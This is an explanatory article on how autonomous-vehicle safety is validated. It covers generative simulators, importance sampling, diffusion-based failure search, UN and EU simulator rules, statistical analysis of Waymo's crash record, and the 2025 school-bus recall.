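In log replay, engineers put a new release of the driving software into a recorded drive while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works well as long as the release drives much as the recorded car did. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the simulator counts a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided.

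In simulators with learned road users, a traffic model receives the simulated test vehicle's latest movements and generates a response for every road user nearby, so when the test vehicle brakes, the car behind can brake too. These simulators usually pass positions and speeds directly to the driving software, so they test prediction and planning but assume perfect perception.

World models can also generate camera images and lidar points, which lets engineers test the whole driving stack, including end-to-end systems that accept only sensor data. However, more of the simulation must then be accurate. *using simulation*, assurance guidance from the University of York, states that the required fidelity depends on the simulation's purpose. A test of sensing needs accurate environmental effects and simulated data that match the raw output of real sensors in detail, but it does not need a detailed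 model of how the vehicle moves.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data that matches Waymo's own sensors. The company argues that simulators trained only on a fleet's own driving can't go far beyond what the fleet has seen, whereas its World Model can produce a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

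Engineers control it in three ways:

- Driving actions: they change what the car does in a recorded scene, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded.
- Scene layout: they change the road, the traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users.
- Language: they ask in words for a different time of day or different weather, or for an entirely invented scene.

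The first control shows the advantage of generation over reconstruction, in which software builds a 3D copy of a recorded street, often from millions of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. The copy becomes inaccurate when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the street from there. A generative model can fill in the missing view, but the filled-in part is a guess, even if it looks convincing. For example, a parked van may have hidden a child from the cameras, and nothing in the recording would lead the model to add the child.

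The World Model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the scene is real. The claim is stronger for the images than for the lidar, since a dashcam records no laser returns to compare with the simulated ones. In its announcement, Waymo gives no measurements of realism and does not mention radar, which the Waymo Driver also uses.

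Baidu has a comparable system for its Apollo robotaxis. *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 100,000 km of virtual road testing a day in an AI-built city where cars brake suddenly and pedestrians emerge from behind obstacles. Waymo cites billions of virtual miles. Neither figure converts into real road miles, because the testers decide how many dangerous scenes each virtual mile contains.

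### Finding failures and counting them

To find a failure, a tester needs only a plausible scene, whether it would happen daily or once in ten years. If the simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, engineers can check whether a real person could move like that and whether the sensor data were realistic, then repeat the scene on a test track. If the scene turns out to be unrealistic, they have only wasted some time.

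Estimating how often the car will injure someone is much harder, because each scene must count in proportion to its frequency on the road. The standard method is importance sampling, which applies the p/q weights used earlier for rare predicted paths to whole scenes. Here p(x) is the probability of scene x on the road, q(x) its probability in the simulation, and c(x) is 1 if the run ends in an injury and 0 otherwise. For N simulated scenes,

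estimated injury rate = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose there are only two scenes, one in which the pedestrian stays on the kerb and one in which the pedestrian steps out. Testers simulate 200,000 passes of each, so q, the share of simulated passes, is 0.5 for both. Nobody is injured when the pedestrian stays on the kerb, but 100 passes end in injury when the pedestrian steps out. The estimated injury rate depends on the probability of the pedestrian stepping out that the testers put into the formula.

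| Assumed probability of a step-out | Weight of each step-out | Estimated injuries per million passes | Meets the limit of one per million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0.02 | 5 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.5 | Yes |

The simulated runs are identical in both rows. A tenfold error in one scene's probability makes the estimated injury rate ten times too low, so an unsafe car passes. With 100 simulated injuries, the 95% interval around the wrong estimate is about 0.4 to 0.6 per million, and more runs would narrow the interval without revealing the error.

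With the right step-out probability, the method needs far fewer simulated passes. At the natural rate of step-outs, testers would need 20 million passes to expect 100 injuries, 50 times as many as with this method. But the probability has to be measured in real traffic, and measuring a 1% step-out rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 independent kerb scenes. Taking the probability from a generative traffic model instead would assume the accuracy that the test is supposed to establish.

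The formula works only if q(x) is above zero wherever an injury is possible. No weight can correct for a scene that the simulator never produces, so the estimate leaves out any injuries in that scene. The simulated outcomes must also be realistic. If simulated pedestrians notice the car and step back twice as often as real ones, the estimated injury rate will be too low even if the scene probabilities are perfect. Nobody has a useful value of p for a scene such as an elephant on the road, so Waymo's more exotic scenes can expose failures but add nothing to an estimated crash rate.

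### A diffusion model that searches for collisions

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to find sensor errors that lead to a crash. Their simulated car approaches a four-way intersection from the south, while one other vehicle arrives from any of the four directions. The car observes the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times, with random errors added, and after each observation it chooses only its acceleration.

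A failure is a run in which the distance between the vehicles falls to zero. For a starting state s₀ and a sequence of errors ε, the model should generate samples from

p(ε | collision, s₀) ∝ p(collision | ε, s₀) · p(ε),

so that an error sequence appears more often if it is likelier to cause a crash and likelier to occur in the first place. The model starts without any crash data. In each round it generates error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the tenth that brought the vehicles closest together. The rounds continue until that closest tenth stops improving or consists of collisions.

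The baseline, the cross-entropy method, also moves towards failures step by step but describes the errors with a Gaussian distribution. To find out what the true failures looked like, Wang and colleagues ran about 770 million simulations with ordinary random errors. Coverage in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety among those true failures the generated failures reproduce.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions with random errors | Collisions, diffusion model | Collisions, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy |
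|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 per million | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 22 per million | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92 per million | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 per million | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model's most impressive result was in the southern case, where it caused a collision in about one of every five runs, compared with one in about 690,000 for random errors. In the north, the baseline found collisions more often than the diffusion model but kept finding similar ones. In the west, even the diffusion model reproduced less than half of the variety of failures, so a developer who fixed every failure it found could still leave a common type unfixed.

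The 21.3% is not a crash rate, and converting it into one would require the weight p(ε)/q(ε) for every sample. A diffusion model gives no exact value for q. Wang and colleagues got their true rates by brute force, which took three weeks on a computer cluster, whereas training the model for the southern case took 16 hours on one old graphics card. Even the brute-force rates don't describe a real sensor, because the researchers chose a noise level that would produce a reasonable number of failures.

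This was a small problem with two vehicles and no images. Wang and colleagues mention other work that applies diffusion models to richer scenes. DrivingGen generates video of dangerous driving, and SAFE-SIM makes a chosen vehicle behave aggressively. Both depend on more outside information. DrivingGen uses recorded failures, and SAFE-SIM uses hand-designed starting paths.

### How realism is scored

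Waymo's public sim agents benchmark tests traffic models. An entrant submits 32 simulated continuations of each recorded scene, and scoring software measures features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and departures from the road. The software then calculates how probable the recorded values are under the distribution of simulated values and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. Like the motion prediction leaderboards, the benchmark has no formal competition in 2026.

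A score of this kind is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. Suppose pedestrians step out 1% of the time, and the score is the average probability that a model assigns to what the pedestrian did. The correct model assigns 99% to staying and 1% to stepping out, so it averages 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980. A model in which pedestrians never step out averages 0.990 and ranks higher.

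Wang and colleagues compared sets of generated and true failures by coverage and by density, which is high when generated failures fall where true failures are common. The diffusion model scored between 0.87 and 0.96 and beat the baseline wherever the baseline found any failures. But both measures require a large set of true failures. Wang and colleagues took these from the same simulator, so the scores show that the model reproduces the simulator's crashes, which may differ from those on a road.

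The most useful measure of generated sensor data is its effect on the driving software. A developer can take a recorded drive, generate new images and lidar for the same positions, and run the same software release on both. If the software detects a pedestrian half a second later in the recording than in the generated version, the simulator is too easy, even if the images look realistic. This comparison requires a recording, so developers can't use it for events they haven't recorded, such as a tornado.

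### From the simulator to the test track

Engineers apply the same idea to the whole vehicle by running a scenario on a track, repeating it in simulation and comparing the results. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that UN Regulation 157 already requires manufacturers of Level 3 systems to show that their simulation agrees with physical tests in the domain where they will use it.

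How closely simulated and real results must agree depends on the scenario. If the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² but the real one reaches only 6 m/s², the real car needs about 2.3 metres more to stop from 50 km/h. This difference would go unnoticed in most scenes, but if the simulated car stopped two metres short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit that pedestrian at about 7 km/h. Simulated and real results can therefore correlate very well on average and still disagree in the scenes that determine whether the car passes.

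Errors in different parts of the simulator also add up. If the generated images make the pedestrian visible 0.2 seconds too early, the simulated car gains another 2.8 metres that it would not have on the road. Together with the braking error, this makes the simulation too optimistic by five metres, though neither error alone exceeds three. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (June 2026) finds that all five credibility frameworks it reviews assess single models, and that the measurements needed to validate a whole assembly are often unavailable, partly because suppliers and manufacturers can't share test data.

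Tests that combine real and virtual elements reduce the gap between simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on a track or a test bed while software adds virtual traffic, so the brakes and tyres are real and no person is in the car's path. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey from October, cites several methods of this type. Virtual pedestrians still reach the car as generated sensor data, so perception remains the least certain part of the test.

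### When the simulator and the judge share the driver's model

Because Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic come from one foundation model, all three could lack a kind of step-out that this model never learned. A release with this fault would still pass its simulated tests, so passing them is not evidence that the fault is absent.

A second problem is that the Driver will tend to learn to exploit any errors in the Critic. Waymo describes an inner loop in which the Driver learns by reinforcement inside the Simulator, with rewards and penalties informed by the Critic. If the Critic accepts passes that are slightly too close to pedestrians, training pushes the Driver towards such passes, and the Critic does not flag them. Waymo also uses the Simulator to test fixes and the Critic to verify them, but does not say whether it keeps separate versions for testing.

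This does not prove that the three share blind spots in practice. Waymo adapts the foundation model separately for each task, and judging a path after seeing the outcome is easier than choosing it beforehand. The World Model also draws on Genie 3's training on general video, which includes much that the fleet has never encountered. Testers can request a step-out that the Simulator would not generate unprompted, but only if they think of it.

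Driving on real roads provides a partial check on the Driver, the simulator and the Critic. In Waymo's outer loop, the Critic searches logs of driverless driving for poor behaviour, and the company generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests it before deployment. Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace this experience. The logs record real events, and a collision is usually evident without the Critic. But a close pass that the Critic doesn't flag never enters the loop. People could look for such misses by reviewing a random sample of the logs that the Critic passed. If they found no problems in 3,000 logs, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of passed logs contained one. Even then, a million passed logs could include up to 1,000 with problems. The logs also come from earlier releases of the Driver.

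The 2026 recalls provided valuable road evidence, but it came from failures on public roads. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that floods and construction zones are ordinary scenes that surely appeared in training, yet Waymo recalled its fleet over each of them within two months. It argues that the problem is not world models as such but familiar elements combining in new ways, with a different speed, traffic flow or temporary sign, and that developers should concentrate on turning each failure into new tests. Waymo's February demonstrations include a flooded cul-de-sac, but the May recall concerned flooded lanes on faster roads, where a car that could handle the cul-de-sac might still fail.

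Physical tests are more independent. A dummy on a test track has real weight and reflects real laser light, and testers can check with a tape measure whether the car stopped in time. But a track can host a few hundred scenarios at most, all chosen by people, and a dummy on rails can't glance at the car and hesitate as a pedestrian might. Track tests also can't measure how often people step out in front of cars, only what happens after they do.

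A developer could also use a simulator and a critic that another team built from different data. If the two critics disagree about a drive, someone should review that drive. Agreement is harder to interpret, since both critics may have learned from similar human driving or the same public videos. An outside simulator would also have to reproduce Waymo's sensors, which requires data that only Waymo has.

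To measure the overlap, developers could remove every step-out from a foundation model's training data and derive a driver, a simulator and a critic from that model. The critic would then evaluate recorded step-outs in which the driver fails to slow, and a second critic built from other data would evaluate the same drives. If the related critic missed many more failures than the outside one, the experiment would confirm the circularity and show how large it is. If both caught nearly all of the failures, sharing a foundation model would matter much less than skeptics fear. Neither of Waymo's posts reports such an experiment.

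### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. The forum's new regulation on automated driving systems, R185, takes effect in January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software. Under R185, assessors must judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Simulation therefore counts as evidence, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible.

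*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of the simulator vendor rFpro, describes the draft of a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The draft required manufacturers to describe their simulation tools, including the assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty. They also had to estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of fidelity and required quality to be proportionate to the risk. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain separately.

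*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out such an assessment in detail. It covers five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD. The manufacturer must keep every version used for certification, trace each result to the set-up that produced it, and justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results. UNECE's Regulation 171, on driver assistance, contains a similar annex.

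Two of the European requirements are particularly relevant to generative simulators. The first is that a simulator with random elements must allow an exact rerun, and the manufacturer must report how much its results vary. A developer can make reruns exact by storing the random numbers and fixing the software and hardware, and can measure the variation by running each scenario many times. The second requirement, which is much harder to meet, is that the scenarios used to validate the simulator must be sufficient to ensure that it performs the same way in other scenarios. Engineers can argue this from physics for a formula describing brakes, but a network that generates pedestrians may behave differently in scenarios unlike those it was trained and validated on, so the distribution shift problem also affects the simulator used for testing.

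The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the US, told NHTSA in February that the draft's credibility rules were extremely prescriptive and extended to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the rules set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing might never end. The second complaint is stronger, because without a benchmark even careful manufacturers can't know when they have tested enough, and careless ones can stop early. But a single threshold for all simulators would make little sense, since a two-metre error that is harmless in one scene can change the outcome of another.

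A more serious weakness is that the evidence comes largely from the manufacturer. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes existing frameworks as largely declarative, with few ways for an outsider to verify the claims. Two proposals from April 2026 would give assessors more ways to check the evidence. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would let them identify missing scenarios and request further evidence, including variations at or beyond the edge of the ODD. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would allow confirmatory tests to be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If that toolchain is the manufacturer's own, any errors in the simulator will also affect the scenarios the assessor chooses. At least some confirmatory tests should therefore take place on a track or in a simulator that the manufacturer did not build.

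## What miles on the road can prove

Driving on public roads avoids the question of whether a simulation is realistic, because the pedestrians, weather and crashes are real. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way without one before its record is good evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average, where λ is constant and no crash makes another more likely. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is

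P(0) = e^(−λn).

To find the highest rate that a clean record still allows, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 3/n per mile. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least one crash with more than 95% probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The figure of 6,000 step-outs without a miss in the kerb safety case comes from the same rule, which bounds the miss rate at 3/6,000, or 0.05%. One crash in n miles raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and three crashes raise it to about 7.8/n.

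NHTSA's recent estimates of the US road death rate range from 1.1 to 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse than 1.1, its operator needs about 272 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), put the figure at 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires data from about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before deployment, so developers also need other kinds of evidence.

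Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but it drove most of those miles in commercial service. The evidence therefore came after the decision to start that service, which is the decision it would have helped most.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from the page's published rates and reductions, using an exact Poisson method that treats the human benchmark as known.

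| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–86%) |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.35 | 7 | 94 | 93% (85–97%) |

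Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, so the comparison does not cover the roads involved in its construction-zone recalls. It weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

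Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, and the two are easy to confuse. According to figures Waymo cites, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower number would make the fleet look nearly 80% worse than it is.

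The result for injuries does not depend on any one of these choices. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction to 74%. The difference would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high. The result for serious injuries could change more easily because it is based on three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it could not obtain the police report in time. If three of the omitted crashes caused serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

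Waymo has also tested whether its cars simply drive at safer times. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study announced in Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), covers 127 million miles through September 2025. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at two to six times the average depending on the day and the crash outcome. Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers at every time of day. For serious-injury crashes, the difference was significant only at some times, mainly late at night.

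The methods come from peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, written mostly by Waymo staff. The latest full comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. Waymo applies the same methods to the newer miles. It also publishes its crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

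### Objections to the comparison

Part of Waymo's safety advantage could come from its newer cars rather than its driving software. Koopman and Widen call such a benefit a "risk subsidy". Waymo addressed this possibility in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

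The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot remove them because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair explanation, but it means the record shows an improvement on average driving and leaves open whether the cars match a careful driver, the standard Koopman proposes. The figures better address another of Koopman and Widen's concerns, that a good average could hide extra harm to pedestrians, because Waymo reports large reductions separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

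The weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. They account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half, and are only 48% below the human benchmark. The count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, regardless of fault. Waymo excludes crashes that involved no contact with its car, even if the car may have contributed, for example by making another driver swerve, because police data would not list the car either. The rule is consistent, but it leaves out one way an unusual driver can cause harm.

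Some harm involves no crash. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the crash data, and cites a Waymo that reportedly delayed an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March.

Waymo sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. In September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate of prevented crashes, with one injured person assumed for each. The uncertainty in Waymo's crash count alone gives a range of about 810 to 870, so 841 is not a minimum.

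Waymo appears to be the only operator that publishes mileage, individual crashes and local human benchmarks together. Every ADS operator must report crashes to NHTSA, but crash rates can't be calculated from those reports without the matching mileage. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes Tesla's published statistics as largely useless because they are too broad and use too general a comparison group. It considers Waymo's approach imperfect but much better. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on its page, hopes that other companies will follow Waymo's example.

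### What the record says about deaths

On surface streets in these five cities, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference and does not report fatal crashes as a separate category.

The serious-injury category includes deaths, so the comparison contains at most three fatal crashes, apart from any with a missing police report. If there were none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national death rate. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.7, and three would raise it to 2.9. A human fleet with the national rate would average three deaths over this distance and would have one or none about 20% of the time.

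The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it counts people killed on all roads, including freeways and rural highways. A proper comparison would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the same city streets.

How soon Waymo's mileage can show that its death rate is below the national one depends on the size of the true difference. If Waymo's rate were 80% lower, about 570 million miles would probably be enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach that total about a year and a half after June 2026. If the rate were 50% lower, it would take nearly 1.9 billion miles.

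The drop in serious injuries doesn't show that deaths have fallen as much. Waymo gives some reason to expect a large reduction in deaths, since its cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or texting. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused these crashes, so the reconstructions cannot include a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

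### Do old miles count for a new release?

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would weaken the statistics, and notes that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected crash rates so far. Waymo accepts that confidence in a new release is a separate matter, and says it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment.

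Waymo reported in 2026 that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. Its school-bus recall report lists driverless releases dated 20 August and 5 November 2025, 11 weeks apart. There may have been others in between, so 11 weeks may overestimate how long one release stays in service. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would drive 44 million miles in that time. The table assumes that a release matches Waymo's past average injury rate and has no serious injuries or deaths.

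| Outcome | Expected from human drivers in 44 million miles | Crashes with this release | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 166 | 30 | 0.92 | 75% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 9 | 0 | 0.068 | 68% lower |
| Death | 0.5 | 0 | 0.068 | 6 times higher |

Waymo drives enough miles to establish an injury record for a single software release. If an update doubled Waymo's injury rate, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change within 14 million miles, which it drives in three to four weeks. By then the update would have caused about nine extra injury crashes.

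A record of no deaths over 44 million miles is almost no evidence that a fleet is less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers would also have no deaths over that distance about 62% of the time, and a fleet twice as deadly would have none 38% of the time. Waymo would have to run the same software for 68 weeks, without fixing anything, to reach 272 million miles.

Cumulative figures also change slowly after a bad software release. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark at the end of March, after more than 220 million miles. Three months and about 50 million miles later, the reduction was still 82%. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the reduction would have fallen to about 79%, but a rise of a fifth would have been lost in rounding.

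### Carrying evidence over

Regression testing is the usual way to connect one release to the next. Engineers keep a collection of scenes, add every failure they find on the road, and check that each new release still passes. This works well for catching known faults that return, but it reveals little about new ones. If developers tune their software against the same scenes for years, it will eventually pass them for reasons that don't carry over to the road.

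A stronger argument uses the old release as a reference. Suppose that two releases drive in the same way except in d situations per mile, and that the new release's behaviour in such a situation leads to a death with probability h. Then

death rate of the new release ≤ death rate of the old release + d · h.

The developer needs new evidence only about the situations in which the releases differ. If they differ once every 1,000 miles, and the developer will accept at most one additional death per 100 million miles, then h, the chance of an additional death in such a situation, must be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 such situations without a death. If the releases differ only once every 100,000 miles, 3,000 situations are enough. Small updates are therefore much easier to justify than large ones, and retraining a whole network can be a very large update.

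Miles driven with an older release provide little direct evidence about new software, but their recordings are useful for comparing the two. A developer can run both releases on millions of miles of recordings and collect the moments when their paths diverge. The developer then has to simulate what happens next, subject to the usual limits of recordings and simulated road users.

A simpler approach is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. With w = 0.5, Waymo's 271 million old miles and 44 million new ones would count as 180 million. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles. But nobody knows w, and a single number is misleading when an update leaves nearly all behaviour unchanged but makes one part of it much worse.

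### The school-bus recall

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 was an update of that kind. In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. Waymo had also designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that these two aims conflicted only after the August release, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. When a car was stopping or had stopped for a bus, the software could determine that the car was obstructing the bus and drive on while children were getting on or off.

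It is unclear from the filing whether the prediction method was a generative model, but the case shows how a change in prediction can alter a decision elsewhere in the software. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not show how the old planning feature would behave with the new predictions. A regression test that scored only prediction accuracy might also have missed the problem, because the fault appeared in how the car acted on the predictions.

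The first event that Waymo links to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, soon after it deployed the release widely. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it and past its extended stop arm, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

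Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, validated it, and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

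On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall. It believed that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It considered the fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The filing followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. It listed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The recall required no further work because every vehicle already had the new software.

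The incidents continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reported nine more in Atlanta since May 2025. If the earliest of those happened in May, it came before the August release and must have had another cause.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later cases. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.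 The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, almost three quarters of those the company owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the software fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not verify that statement, and notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).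 A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

### How to tell whether a repair worked

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide deployment of the faulty release in mid-September and 17 November 2025, and more than 120 million from then until the end of June 2026. Suppose NHTSA had identified 50 incidents. A split of 20 before the fix and 30 after would mean the rate per mile fell by more than three quarters, while 5 before and 45 after would mean it rose by about a third. NHTSA's public statement is consistent with either case. Miles are also a poor measure here because most are driven nowhere near a school bus. A better denominator would be the number of times a Waymo encountered a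 stopped school bus, which neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published.

Waymo's statement that it received no citations from the end of March to early November is evidence that the citation rate fell. Before the fix took full effect, the company received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have expected 34 citations in the roughly 20 weeks of school covered by the statement. By the rule of three, the true rate is now at most 0.15 a week, a fall of about 90%, provided that the police and school districts are enforcing the law as they did before. That condition is a weak point because an illegal pass often leads to no citation, as with the first event in Waymo's own filing. The record since March is also evidence only for the software and procedures in use since then, so it does not show that the November fix was adequate.

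The filing describes the November validation only as successful. A team can validate a repair by replaying the recorded failures with the new software. If the car now waits, the fault the engineers diagnosed is probably gone. In the January case, however, the car stopped, then drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. Replaying the autumn failures would not have tested that. The repair therefore has to pass a test of whether the car stays stopped until the bus has finished, and the test has to count failures from every cause, including errors by remote workers.

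Such a test is practical, unlike one for deaths. Suppose one encounter with a stopped school bus in 200 ended in an illegal pass before a repair. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now at most a tenth of that, Waymo would need 6,000 encounters without an illegal pass. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would reach that number in two weeks. The company could keep driverless cars away from schools at pick-up times, as Austin asked, and gather those encounters with a safety driver on board, to avoid exposing children to an unproven repair.

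A count of violations should not rely only on the cars' own records, because software that fails to recognise a school bus's signals may also fail to record the encounter. In Austin, cameras on the buses documented the violations, and the school district continued to find them after Waymo installed its fix.

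## What regulators accept as evidence

An Austin school district with cameras on its buses found that Waymo's cars were still passing the buses illegally after a repair meant to stop this. Waymo did not need an authority's approval before using the repair on the road, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before a manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026, countries from both systems adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules list the evidence a manufacturer must produce, but set no measurable level of safety that the evidence must demonstrate.

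### One set of rules under two agreements

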